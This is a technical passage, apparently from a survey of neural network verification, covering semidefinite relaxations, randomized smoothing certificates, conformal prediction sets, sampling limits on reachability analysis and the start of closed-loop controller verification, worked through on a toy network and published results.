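Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, treat all layers together, so they need no new ellipsoid after each ReLU. For a neuron with input z and output a, they keep the triangle relaxation's two lower inequalities, a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z, and replace the upper one with an equation:

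a² = a·z

The equation forces a to equal either 0 or z, so the three conditions together define the ReLU exactly. Quadratic conditions can also describe the input region. A ball needs one, and a box needs one per coordinate, such as x1² ≤ 1.

On the toy network, the method can be followed by hand. Write a1 and a2 for the two ReLU outputs, so that y = a1 + a2, and let d = a1 − a2. Adding the equations a1² = a1·z1 and a2² = a2·z2 and rearranging gives

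(y − x1)² + (d − x2)² = x1² + x2²

so y is at most x1 + √(x1² + x2²). On the square, this is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41, which proves that y is at most 2.5 without any splitting. The triangle relaxation stopped at 3 because it has no condition that links the two neurons in this way.

In general, the verifier looks for a weighted sum of the conditions that implies the claim. This search is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which a matrix must be positive semidefinite, meaning the quadratic expression it defines is never negative. For the toy network, the program also returns 2.41.

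Fazlyab and colleagues' method can add a condition for every pair of neurons, based on the fact that the ReLU's slope always lies between 0 and 1. With n neurons, this raises the number of weights from about n to about n². In their experiments, pairing neurons in different layers tightened the bounds a great deal, but pairing neurons within a layer did not.

The DeepSDP paper tests its method on random networks with ten inputs, each of which can vary by 0.2 in either direction. The table gives the average upper bound over 100 networks for each depth.

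| Hidden layers | Exact maximum | DeepSDP | Linear relaxation | DeepSDP time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.81 | 0.8 s |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 7.62 | 8.3 s |
| 3 | – | 11.08 | 50.60 | 34 s |
| 5 | – | 218.8 | 3,004.9 | 165 s |

The linear relaxation took negligible time. At two layers, its bound is almost four times the true maximum, while DeepSDP's is 24% too high. For deeper networks there are no exact values, so the table cannot show how far DeepSDP's bound exceeds the true maximum.

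Researchers have since tightened these programs with *doubly non-negative* relaxations, which also require the product of two non-negative quantities to be non-negative. In the toy network, a1 − z1 and a2 − z2 are never negative, but the semidefinite program treats their product as a separate unknown, and the solution behind the bound of 2.41 sets it to −0.21. Requiring the product to be non-negative lowers the bound to 2.31 or less. *(DNN)^2* (2026) reports that such relaxations are often exact on small networks and proposes a faster way to solve them, which needs an extra step to certify the solution.

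### Ellipsoids for random inputs

Ellipsoids are a natural choice when the input is random and follows a Gaussian distribution, because the points of equal probability density form ellipsoids. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, start from the set

(x − μ)ᵀ · Σ⁻¹ · (x − μ) ≤ χ²ₙ(p)

where μ is the mean, Σ the covariance matrix and χ²ₙ(p) the p-quantile of the chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom. This set contains the input with probability p. If a verifier proves that every input in it leads to an allowed output, the output is allowed with probability at least p. The guarantee is only a lower bound, since inputs outside the ellipsoid may also lead to allowed outputs.

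Suppose the toy network's two inputs are independent and Gaussian, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. For p = 95% and two inputs, the quantile is 5.99, so the ellipsoid is a disc of radius 1.22. The output y is at most 2.45 on this disc, so the probability that y is at most 2.45 is at least 95%. The actual probability is about 99.3%.

The calculation depends on the assumed distribution being correct. If only the mean and covariance are known, Chebyshev's inequality gives n/(1 − p), here 40, in place of the quantile, which makes the disc 2.6 times as wide. Analysts can also calibrate an ellipsoid on samples, as conformal methods do. Fazlyab and colleagues demonstrated their method on random networks with two inputs, two outputs and 10 to 50 hidden neurons.

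### Round regions in fast verifiers

According to *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the running time of semidefinite programs grows roughly as the cube of the number of neurons, which makes them impractical above about 10,000 neurons. Verifiers that bound each neuron with one line above and one below are much faster, but they build those lines for a box. When the input region is a ball in n dimensions, the corners of the box around it are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, so the bounds can be looser by the same factor.

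SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes of the lines and uses a semidefinite argument to move them closer to the network's output. For the ball of radius √2 around the toy network's square, the ordinary method gives y ≤ x1 + 2, which is at most 3.41 on the ball. SDP-CROWN gives y ≤ x1 + 1.41, which is at most 2.83 on the ball and 2.41 on the square. The value 2.83 is the network's exact maximum on the ball. The correction adds only one parameter per layer.

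Chiu and colleagues tested SDP-CROWN on a CIFAR-10 network with 65,000 neurons. It proved 63.5% of the images robust over an l2 ball, taking 73 seconds per image. α-CROWN proved 2.5% robust, and two branch-and-bound methods proved 5% and 6%. But multiplying together an upper bound on each layer's sensitivity proved 47.5% robust in almost no time. Such a crude method can succeed only if the network is not very sensitive to its input. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports that SDP-CROWN can become much less effective on networks trained without limits on their sensitivity, and proposes a version for such networks.

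### Dividing the margin by the sensitivity

A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs. This leads to a certificate in the shape of a ball. Suppose that every class score has Lipschitz constant L, and that the highest score leads the next by a margin m. Moving the input by a distance r lowers the leader by at most L·r and raises any rival by at most L·r. The classification therefore cannot change while

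r < m / (2L)

The certificate holds in the norm used to define L. A claim about a single output doesn't need the factor of 2. The toy network has an l2 Lipschitz constant of 2 and outputs 0 at the origin, so y is at most 2.5 within an l2 distance of 1.25 from the origin. This ball covers all but 2.8% of the square.

In the l∞ norm, the Lipschitz constant is also 2, so the certificate is a square that reaches 1.25 in each direction and contains the whole input region. At the region's original size, the constant gives the exact bound y ≤ 2. The true constant of a large network is hard to compute, so the usual shortcut is to multiply the constants of its layers. For the toy network, this product is still 2 in the l2 norm but 4 in the l∞ norm. In the l∞ norm, the shortcut therefore gives y ≤ 4, the same bound as interval arithmetic.

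Many researchers therefore build or train networks to have small Lipschitz constants. One example is SortNet, which had the highest certified accuracy at 8/255 among the certified training methods compared earlier. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that certificates from global Lipschitz constants can be ten times faster to compute than those from randomized smoothing, but work with fewer architectures and often cover smaller regions.

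### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing makes a new classifier out of an existing one. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy and returns the most common class. If the top class has a probability of at least pA under the noise and every other class at most pB, the smoothed classifier's answer is the same everywhere within an l2 distance of

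R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With the cautious choice pB = 1 − pA, the radius is σ·Φ⁻¹(pA).

The formula holds even for the least favourable network that fits these probabilities, in which a flat boundary separates the two classes at distance σ·Φ⁻¹(pA) from the input. Once the input reaches that boundary, half of its noisy copies fall on the other side. *ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) derives the same result from a Lipschitz constant, using the fact that the noise limits how fast the class probabilities can change, whatever the original network does.

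Nobody can compute pA exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it. If σ is 0.25 and 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies of an image get the same label, the lower confidence limit on pA, with a 0.1% chance of error, is about 0.989. The radius is then 0.25 × 2.29 = 0.57. Even if all 100,000 copies got the same label, the radius could not exceed 0.95. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the noise typically has a length of almost 14.

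The certificate covers every point in the ball, including the worst an attacker could find. Sampling affects only the confidence that the certificate is correct. With a 0.1% chance of error per image, we would expect up to ten of 10,000 certificates to be wrong. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network deployed without the noise and the vote.

A certificate also does not show that the classifier's answer is right. Cullen and colleagues describe a useless classifier that gives the same class with probability 0.75 for every input, yet each input gets a certificate of radius 0.67σ. An image that an attacker has already altered can get a certificate too.

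### Balls, cubes and dimension

A cube that allows each coordinate to change by up to ε has corners at an l2 distance of ε·√d from its centre, where d is the number of coordinates. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 coordinates, so an l2 ball that contains the l∞ cube of radius 8/255 needs a radius of 1.74. The certificate of radius 0.57 above covers only a cube of radius 2.6/255. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 coordinates, the l2 ball around the 8/255 cube has a radius of 12.2.

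Other noise can suit other norms. Adding uniform noise to each pixel means drawing a point from a cube around the image. Moving the image moves the cube, and the share of the cube's volume that no longer overlaps the original is at most the l1 length of the move divided by the cube's width. Uniform noise from −λ to λ therefore gives an l1 radius of 2λ·(pA − ½). *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) collects CIFAR-10 results in which Yang and others certify 48% of images at an l1 radius of 2, compared with 16% for an earlier method with Laplace noise.

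Uniform noise from a cube protects far less well than Gaussian noise against changes within a cube, even though the shapes match. If every pixel shifts slightly, the overlap between the original and shifted noise cubes shrinks by a factor just below 1 in each of the 3,072 dimensions, and these factors multiply. With a standard deviation of 0.25 and pA = 0.99, the formulas that Hong and colleagues list give an l∞ radius of 0.05/255 for uniform noise and 2.7/255 for Gaussian noise.

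Yang and others also proved in 2020 that a better choice of noise cannot remove the dependence on the input dimension d. If a method uses only the class frequencies under noise, the l∞ radii at which it can certify a useful share of inputs shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√d. The theorem does not apply to methods that use the network's internal structure. On CIFAR-10 at an l∞ radius of 8/255, Hong and colleagues list certified accuracies of 25% and 32% for two earlier smoothing methods, below SortNet's 40%. The 25% may even be too high, because their l2 table gives the same method 9% at a radius of 1.75, almost exactly the l2 radius needed to cover the l∞ ball, though the two figures may come from different networks.

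### Certificates in the shape of an ellipsoid

A network is usually more sensitive in some directions than in others, and a round certificate has to stop at the nearest class boundary. If each coordinate i gets Gaussian noise with its own standard deviation σᵢ, the certificate becomes an ellipsoid:

(δ1/σ1)² + … + (δd/σd)² ≤ r²

Here δ is the change to the input, and r is the value of the radius formula when σ is 1. The largest ball inside this ellipsoid has radius r times the smallest σᵢ. Eiras and colleagues define a *proxy radius*, r times the geometric mean of the σᵢ, which is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the ellipsoid.

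ANCER chooses the noise separately for each image to maximize the volume of the certified region, while aiming to keep the ellipsoid large enough to contain that image's best round certificate. The table gives average radii, counting misclassified images as zero. In the l1 rows, the noise is uniform and the certificates are stretched l1 balls.

| Data and norm | Same noise for all images | Round, tuned per image | ANCER, largest ball | ANCER, proxy radius |
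|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 0.722 | 1.117 | 1.449 | 1.772 |
| ImageNet, l2 | 1.098 | 1.234 | 1.810 | 1.981 |
| CIFAR-10, l1 | 0.775 | 0.946 | 0.980 | 1.104 |
| ImageNet, l1 | 0.683 | 0.729 | 0.730 | 1.513 |

Tuning the noise for each image violates the radius formula's assumption that the noise is the same at every point of the certified region, because an altered image would get its own noise. ANCER therefore stores each region it has certified, and in the results above it abstains whenever two regions overlap. This slows prediction as the memory fills up. It also makes the outcome depend on the order of the images, because if an altered image arrives before the original, the region that would protect it has not been stored yet.

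Hong and colleagues' method does not use the memory. In their most successful variant, a small network takes the clean image as input and sets both the scale of the noise and a fixed offset for each pixel. At an l2 radius of 1, they certify 77% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 45% for the best earlier method they list. At a radius of 2.25, the figures are 65% and 23%. For l∞ changes of 8/255, they report 70%.

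A deployed system could not provide the protection these figures describe. The proof fixes the noise settings at their values for the clean image, but a system under attack receives only the altered image and must compute its settings from that. The offset makes this gap especially serious because, in the extreme case, the small network could recognise the clean image and add a pattern that reveals its class. The certificate would then be very large, even though an attacker could still change the answer by misleading the small network. Hong and colleagues observe large offsets in practice.

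Their other two variants use the same noise settings for every image and do not have this problem, but they achieve much less. Noise learned once for the whole dataset improved the certified radius modestly and the volume considerably. A fixed pattern with less noise at the centre of the image improved the radius only slightly on MNIST and reduced it on CIFAR-10.

### Volume and the weakest direction

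The case for measuring volume is that reporting only a ball understates what the method has proved. On the toy network, the largest ball around the origin on which y stays at or below 1.9 has radius 0.95. The claim also holds throughout an ellipse that reaches 0.95 along x1 and 1.65 along x2, which has 73% more area. Eiras and colleagues show altered photographs that look the same as the originals and lie outside the best ball but inside the ellipsoid.

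But an attacker can choose the direction. On the toy network, a change of only 0.95 along x1 still reaches the limit, however far the ellipse extends along x2. In high dimensions, volume can rise while protection falls. For example, halving a round certificate in one of 3,072 dimensions and extending it by 1% in all the others multiplies its volume by about nine trillion and increases its proxy radius by about 1%, but it also halves the change an attacker needs to leave the certified region.

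For l2 changes on CIFAR-10, ANCER increased the largest enclosed ball by 30% over the best round certificates, so protection in the weakest direction also improved. For l1 changes on ImageNet, it more than doubled the proxy radius but barely changed the radius in the weakest direction. Hong and colleagues accordingly call their equivalent of the proxy radius an auxiliary measure, not a formal guarantee.

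Eiras and colleagues avoid the difficulty with a stricter criterion, calling one certificate superior to another only if its region contains the other's. Containment can also be used to check whether a certificate covers a stated input region. If an engineer knows that a sensor's errors are larger along some axes than others, an ellipsoid may contain all of those errors where a ball of the same volume would not. If an attacker is limited only by l2 distance, the input region is a ball, and an ellipsoid with the same center covers it only if the ellipsoid's shortest semi-axis is at least as long as the ball's radius. Whether such a ball describes the changes that a system will meet in use is a separate question.

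## Conformal sets

Verifiers that use boxes, zonotopes, polytopes or ellipsoids need a network's weights. Calibrating a conformal set only requires running the network on random inputs, so the network can have any size and architecture. The set's *coverage* is the probability that it contains the output for one more random input. The coverage guarantee applies only to random inputs from the same source as the calibration inputs, and some of the network's outputs may lie outside the set.

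Statisticians developed conformal prediction to turn a model's prediction into a set that probably contains the true answer, such as the real class of an image. Verification usually applies the same arithmetic to the network's own outputs.

### Building the set

The most common version, split conformal prediction, has four steps.

1. Choose a score, a function that gives each output a number, with higher numbers for more unusual outputs. If the score itself depends on data, those data must be separate from the calibration sample, hence the name "split".
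2. Draw K calibration samples and compute their scores.
3. Choose a miss rate α, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and take the score q at rank ⌈(K + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. The conformal set consists of every output whose score is at most q.

The method works because a new score is equally likely to land in any of the K + 1 positions among the sorted scores. The chance that it lands at or below rank k is therefore at least k/(K + 1), which is at least 1 − α for the chosen rank. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution. With α = 5%, K must be at least 19. For smaller samples, the rank exceeds K and the set must contain every possible output.

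For an upper bound on the toy network's output y, the score can be y itself. Suppose an analyst draws 999 inputs uniformly from the square and sets α to 5%. The rank is 950, so the bound is the 950th smallest output. It will be close to the value that y exceeds with probability 5%, which is 4 − √4.8, or about 1.81. Since y is never negative, the conformal set is roughly [0, 1.81].

This set is smaller than the reachable set, [0, 2], so it is not an enclosure. An analyst who treated it as one would accept the false claim that y is at most 1.9. At 99% coverage the bound would be about 1.96, and the analyst would not accept the claim. The misses are also concentrated along the right edge of the square. Every input with x1 above 0.905 gives an output above 1.81, so the set covers none of these outputs.

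### Average coverage and actual coverage

The guarantee for a conformal set C and a new output Y is

P(Y ∈ C) ≥ 1 − α

This probability is an average over all the calibration samples the analyst might have drawn. The sample actually drawn may give a set with higher or lower coverage. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) gives the distribution of this coverage as Beta(K + 1 − l, l), where l is (K + 1)·α rounded down.

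With 19 calibration samples and α = 5%, the bound is the largest of the 19 scores, and its coverage follows Beta(19, 1). The average coverage is 95%, but the probability that it falls below 90% is 0.9^19, or about 14%. With 999 samples, the coverage lies between 93.6% and 96.3% about 95% of the time, but it is still below 95% about half the time.

An analyst who wants a guarantee for the sample in hand can state, with a confidence of at least 1 − β over the draw of the calibration sample, that the coverage is at least 1 − α. This is called a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. For 95% coverage with 95% confidence, the bound for the toy network is the 961st smallest output instead of the 950th, which raises it from about 1.81 to about 1.85. A guarantee at these levels needs a calibration sample of at least 59, because 0.95^59 is just under 5%.

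If the claim is already fixed, no calibration is necessary. In the holdout method, the analyst draws fresh samples, counts the violations and computes an upper limit on their true rate. For example, the false claim that y is at most 1.9 has a true violation rate of 2.6%, so 999 samples would typically produce about 26 violations, which gives an upper limit of about 3.6% at 95% confidence.

Dietrich and colleagues warn against mixing the two methods. The conformal guarantee requires α to be fixed in advance, so an analyst may not count the violations first and then choose α to match, as an earlier comparison did. Correcting for all the counts that could have occurred makes this valid but loosens the bound. If none of 999 samples violates a claim, the holdout method gives an upper bound of 0.30% on the violation rate at 95% confidence, while the corrected conformal bound is 0.99%.

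### Exchangeability

The conformal guarantee requires the calibration samples and the new sample to be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their order leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable.

The simplest way to break this condition is to use the network on inputs from a different distribution. Suppose the toy network's inputs are uniform over the whole square during calibration but only over its right half during use. The share of outputs above 1.81 then doubles to 10%. If the inputs all fall on the right edge, every output exceeds the bound. The calibration data would not reveal either change.

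Exchangeability also fails when an attacker alters the new input, or when the calibration data include examples the network was trained on. Successive states of a moving system are not exchangeable either, so methods for control loops, such as *PCA-DDReach* (2025), calibrate on whole simulated trajectories. *PCA-DDReach* also uses *robust conformal inference*, which adjusts the bound to allow for distribution shift.

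### Equal coverage, different sizes

With more than one output, the score determines the shape of the set. Measuring distance from the centre in the l∞ norm gives a cube, and measuring it in the l2 norm gives a ball. Rescaling by the outputs' covariance matrix turns the ball into an ellipsoid.

The pair (z1, z2) inside the toy network shows how much the shape matters. For uniform inputs, these pairs spread evenly over a diamond of area 8. The table compares three sets centred at the origin, each with exactly 95% coverage.

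| Shape | Condition | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Zonotope (diamond) | \|z1\| + \|z2\| ≤ 1.95 | 7.6 |
| Ellipsoid (disc) | distance from origin ≤ 1.69 | 9.0 |
| Box | \|z1\| ≤ 1.68 and \|z2\| ≤ 1.68 | 11.3 |

The disc and the box are both larger than the reachable set, yet each leaves out 5% of it. So a large conformal set is no closer to enclosing the reachable set than a small one. The diamond is smallest here because the data fill a diamond. For Gaussian outputs, the smallest set would be an ellipsoid.

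### Zono-conformal prediction

In practice, the analyst has to learn a good shape from data. Flexible conformal methods generally use one data set to learn the shape and another to calibrate its size. *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (Lützow, Eichelbeck and colleagues, 2025) does both at once with a single data set. Its sets are meant to contain the true answer, not just the network's output.

They start from a trained network and add an unknown offset to each output and to a random tenth of the hidden-layer biases. A linear approximation gives the effect of each offset on the outputs, and these effects become the generators of a zonotope centred on the network's prediction. A linear program then finds the offset sizes that make the zonotopes as small as possible while each one contains the true answer for its calibration point. Because an offset in a hidden layer affects different inputs differently,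 the zonotope changes shape from one input to the next.

Lützow and colleagues tested the method on ten regression and four classification tasks, with 30 networks per task. They set aside 10% of each data set for calibration and 15% for testing. Zonotopes were generally smaller than boxes, and much smaller where the outputs were strongly correlated, for example in predicting a solar installation's power output over the next four hours. On one synthetic task and on a data set of blog posts, the zonotopes were almost boxes and had little benefit.

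However, the guarantee is weaker. If the linear program fits p sizes to n calibration points and discards no outliers, theory guarantees only an average miss rate of at most p/(n + 1). More flexible shapes need more parameters and can overfit the calibration sample. The next table gives the highest miss rate compatible with the guarantee at 90% confidence. The boxes come from calibrating each output separately.

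| Task | Outputs | Boxes, no outliers removed | Zonotopes, no outliers removed | Boxes, five removed | Zonotopes, five removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 2 | 5.0% | 25.1% | 26.2% | 49.3% |
| Photovoltaic | 4 | 0.8% | 5.8% | 5.4% | 10.4% |
| SCM1D | 4 | 0.7% | 2.3% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| RF1 | 8 | 1.3% | 3.0% | 10.9% | 6.2% |

On the Energy data set, the method fits about 15 sizes to only about 77 calibration points, so its guarantee is very weak. RF1 is an exception to the general pattern because removing five outliers separately for each of its eight outputs can exclude up to 40 points. This weakens the guarantee for boxes more than the extra parameters weaken the guarantee for zonotopes.

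On the test data, zonotopes covered nearly as many points as boxes, so these guarantees may be pessimistic. Lützow and colleagues excluded methods that need extra data to learn a shape, so their experiments don't show how zonotopes compare with conformal ellipsoids.

### Millions of outputs

A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel of an image, for example to mark the road in a street scene. One such network, BiSeNet, produces about 8.3 million scores per image. If an analyst calibrated each score separately, the small chances of error would add up, and the guarantee for all the scores together would be useless.

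Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) describe a simple way around this in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*. The analyst divides each output's deviation from its average by a typical scale for that output and uses the largest ratio as the score. Calibrating this score gives a box that covers all the outputs jointly. But in so many dimensions the box can be far too large, and it doesn't account for any dependence between the outputs.

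An earlier paper by much of the same team, *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*, combines a conformal set with an enclosure. It has three steps:

1. Train a small ReLU network, the surrogate, to imitate the large one.
2. Compute an enclosure of the surrogate's outputs with the verifier NNV.
3. Calibrate a conformal box for the difference between the two networks, and add it to the enclosure.

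The large network's output is the surrogate's output plus the difference. The surrogate's output always lies in the enclosure, and the difference lies in the box with the stated probability, so the large network's output lies in the sum of the two sets with that probability. If the surrogate is accurate, the box is small and the combined set mostly keeps the shape of the enclosure. But when many pixels can change, an accurate surrogate is difficult to train and NNV runs out of memory.

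Hashemi and colleagues therefore replace the small network with what they call a clipping block. They run the large network on a few thousand random inputs and take the convex hull of the outputs. The surrogate is the large network followed by a step that moves each output to the closest point of this hull. Its outputs lie in the hull by construction, so no verifier is needed. Conformal calibration then bounds the distance between the large network's output on a new input and the surrogate's. To make this practical, they first compress the outputs to the directions in which they vary most. The calibrated box also allows for the compression error.

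Each analysis used 4,000 runs for the hull and 8,000 for calibration, with the second-largest calibration score as the bound. This supports 99.7% confidence that coverage is at least 99.9%. If the true miss rate were 0.1%, 8,000 runs would contain eight misses on average, and the chance of seeing at most one would be 0.3%.

| Images | Parameters | Output scores | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung X-rays | 14.8 million | 262,144 | 5.6 min |
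| Eye scans (OCTA-500) | 5.5 million | 92,416 | 9.8 min |
| Street scenes (CamVid) | 12.5 million | 8,294,400 | 18.3 min |

On the same hardware, α,β-CROWN and NNV ran out of memory on these three networks. To measure how conservative the method is, Hashemi and colleagues ran BiSeNet a million times on variations of one street scene. The ranges they observed were on average 53% as wide as the computed ones, and only about three outputs in a million fell outside the set, although the guarantee allowed a thousand. The computed set was considerably larger than 99.9% coverage required, at least for this image.

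### Random changes and chosen changes

These results assume that the changes to the image are random and follow a distribution chosen by the analyst, usually a uniform one. Here, a pixel counts as robust if its class stays the same over the whole conformal set, but an attacker could still know of a change to the image that alters the pixel's class.

The gap between a conformal bound and the worst case can be very large in high dimensions. In the BiSeNet test, 124,413 values could change (three colour values for each of 41,471 pixels). If a score is the sum of these changes, each between −ε and ε, an attacker can raise it by 124,413·ε. If the changes are instead independent and uniformly random, they mostly cancel, and the sum stays below about 630·ε with 99.9% probability. A conformal bound would therefore be about 200 times smaller than the worst case. Real networks are more complex than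 this sum, but the same cancellation makes random changes a poor way to estimate the effect of an attack.

This also affects comparisons with randomized smoothing, which protects against every change within its radius. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, Hashemi and colleagues left less than 0.1% of pixels undecided at an l2 radius of 0.82, compared with 28% for a leading smoothing method. They acknowledge that the two guarantees differ. Most of the apparent advantage may come from their guarantee being easier to meet.

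### From coverage to distance

A conformal set can have high coverage and still miss a distant output if that output is rare enough. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026) examines how many samples it takes to rule this out. The paper measures error by the *Hausdorff distance*, the largest distance from any point of either set to the nearest point of the other.

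Their setting is a system that starts somewhere in an n-dimensional set and moves for a time T according to fixed laws. An estimator sees only the end points of N independently sampled trajectories and must recover the reachable set to within a distance r. Let R be the radius of a ball with the same volume as the starting set, and let L limit how quickly neighbouring trajectories can separate. They prove that if

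N < (e^(L·T) · R / r)^n · ln(1/(2δ)) / 2^(n+1)

then every estimator fails with a probability greater than δ on at least one system in the class. The number of samples therefore grows exponentially with the dimension. This holds even though the class excludes sets with thin spikes and regions that the sampling almost never reaches. Without such restrictions, no fixed sample size would be enough for every system.

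Suppose that the motion does not stretch the set at all, so the factor e^(L·T) is 1. For an accuracy of a tenth of the radius (R/r = 10) and a failure probability of δ = 0.05, the formula gives these minimum sample sizes:

| Dimensions | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 4 | about 720 |
| 6 | about 18,000 |
| 8 | about 450,000 |
| 12 | about 281 million |

Stretching makes matters worse. If L·T is 1, the 12-dimensional figure rises by a factor of about 160,000.

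The proof compares two balls that are identical except for the position of a small hole, whose radius is slightly more than 2r. An estimator can tell them apart only if a sample lands where one of the holes would be. With r = R/10, the hole takes up about 0.2^n of the volume, which in 12 dimensions is four parts in a billion.

Overlooking a hole in the reachable set is harmless for safety, since an estimate that fills it in is only too large. The theorem therefore doesn't directly set a lower limit on the work needed to find every dangerous state. But similar arithmetic applies to a small, separate piece of the reachable set. If its radius is a tenth of the main part's, uniform samples in n dimensions land in it about once in 10^n tries. In six dimensions, it takes about three million samples to have a 95% chance of hitting it.

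The number of samples required could be much higher than the lower limit. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues also prove an upper limit, a number of samples that is always enough to get within r of every reachable point. With the same settings and uniform sampling in six dimensions, the upper limit is about 120 billion. The two limits grow at the same rate as r shrinks, but they are far apart for any particular problem.

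In simulations of a robot arm, the error also fell more slowly in higher dimensions. The measured rates imply that halving the error takes about 12 times as many samples with four state variables and 65 times as many with eight. A search for extreme end points reduced these factors to about 7 and 23. The theorem does not cover such searches, because their samples are not independent. It also does not cover methods that use the system's equations or a network's weights, as verifiers do.

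### Sample sizes for rare failures

The number of samples needed to bound how often a fixed claim fails depends on how rare the failures must be, not on the dimension. If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in N independent samples is (1 − p)^N. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below p requires this chance to be at most 5%, which takes about 3/p samples with no failures.

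Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is at most one in a billion takes about three billion samples without a failure, or about 4.7 billion if one failure occurs. Raising the confidence to 99.9% only increases the number of failure-free samples needed from 3.0 to 6.9 billion. A conformal set with an average miss rate of one in a billion needs at least 999,999,999 calibration samples, because K calibration samples cannot guarantee an average miss rate below 1/(K + 1).

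A computer that runs a small network 10,000 times a second could finish three billion runs in three and a half days. But collecting that many independent real-world examples is usually impossible, so most of the inputs would have to come from a simulator or an assumed distribution. At such low failure rates, a small error in that distribution can matter more than the sampling error. For example, if the simulator never produces a type of input that makes up one in ten million real cases, that type alone could raise the failure rate to a hundred times the target.

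### Restoring coverage under attack

Sound bounds can restore the conformal guarantee when an attacker alters the input. The toy network's output exceeds 1.81 for 5% of uniform inputs. Suppose an attacker can then move each coordinate by up to 0.05. Since the network's Lipschitz constant in the l∞ norm is 2, the output changes by at most 0.1. The altered output is therefore at most 1.91 with a probability of at least 95% over the random original input, whichever change the attacker chooses.

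*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Kuipers and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to classifiers, using a verifier to compute the bounds. The conformal set is a list of classes that should include the correct one. A class's score is 1 minus the probability that the network assigns to it, and the list includes every class whose score is at most the calibrated threshold. An attack raises the correct class's score and can remove that class from the list.

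The first variant, VRCP-I, keeps the threshold unchanged and applies the verifier to each new input. For every class, the verifier computes a lower bound on the score over all inputs within the attack radius ε of that input. The class goes on the list if this bound is at most the threshold. The unaltered input is within ε of the altered one, so the bound for the correct class cannot exceed that class's score on the unaltered input. That score is at most the threshold with probability at least 1 − α, so the list includes the correct class with at least the same probability.

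The second variant, VRCP-C, applies the verifier during calibration. It replaces each calibration score with an upper bound on the worst score within ε, which raises the threshold. Prediction is then faster because each new input needs only an ordinary run of the network, but a change in ε requires a new calibration.

Both proofs hold for any sound verifier and any norm it supports. Loose bounds make the lists longer, but the coverage guarantee still holds. Jeary and colleagues used CROWN-family linear bounds and tested the methods under l2 attacks with a target coverage of 90%. The attack radius was 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and 0.02 for the other two data sets. Each table cell gives the coverage and the average number of classes on the list.

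| Method | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | TinyImageNet (200 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal | 87.8%, 1.7 | 89.0%, 6.7 | 88.6%, 38.2 |
| Smoothing (RSCP+) | 100%, 10 | 100%, 100 | 100%, 200 |
| Smoothing with score adjustment | 98.3%, 8.4 | 92.5%, 26.4 | 93.1%, 90.6 |
| VRCP-I | 98.6%, 4.5 | 97.1%, 22.5 | 95.8%, 72.5 |
| VRCP-C | 99.5%, 5.0 | 98.3%, 23.7 | 96.5%, 77.8 |

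The plain smoothing method listed every class for every image, which is valid but useless. The verifier-based lists were shorter, but still about two to three and a half times as long as the ordinary ones. Because the attacks were very weak, the verifier-based lists made up a coverage shortfall of only one to two percentage points. Their coverage was well above the target, a sign that the bounds are loose. The networks were not trained for robustness, and certified training would probably shorten the lists.

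The benefit is clearer on small regression tasks, in which a network predicts a range for the total reward that simulated agents will collect. On one task, an l∞ attack of radius 0.04 reduced the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction to 74.5%, below the 90% target. VRCP-C raised coverage to 96.6%, with ranges about 1.6 times as long.

*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) pursues the same goal with networks whose sensitivity has a known limit, much as in the toy example. For ordinary networks, the method works only where a verifier gives useful bounds. Jeary and colleagues tested small and medium-sized networks and expect the bounds to become too loose on large ones. α,β-CROWN and NNV ran out of memory on the segmentation networks above, so they could not supply any bounds there.

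## Neural networks in a control loop

Unlike an image classifier, which runs once per image, a network that steers a drone runs many times a second, and each of its actions changes its next input. To verify such a system, a tool has to track a set of possible states through time, a process called closed-loop reachability.

Most neural controllers work in fixed control periods. At the start of each period, the network reads the system's state, such as its position and speed, and picks an action. The action then stays constant until the next period while the physical system moves. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, set out the calculation for one period:

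1. Enclose all the actions that the network can choose on the current set of states.
2. Join the states and actions into one set of state-action pairs.
3. Use the equations of motion, with the action held constant, to enclose every state that the system can reach by the end of the period and every state it passes through on the way.
4. Drop the actions and start again from the final set of states.

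The states between control steps matter because a robot could hit an obstacle before the next step. The system is safe if none of the enclosures touches the unsafe region.

In a single pass through a network, a loose enclosure only makes the final answer loose, but in a control loop the excess from each step becomes part of the input to the next. If each step widens the set by an extra 1%, the set is about 145 times too wide after 500 steps.

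### The wrapping effect

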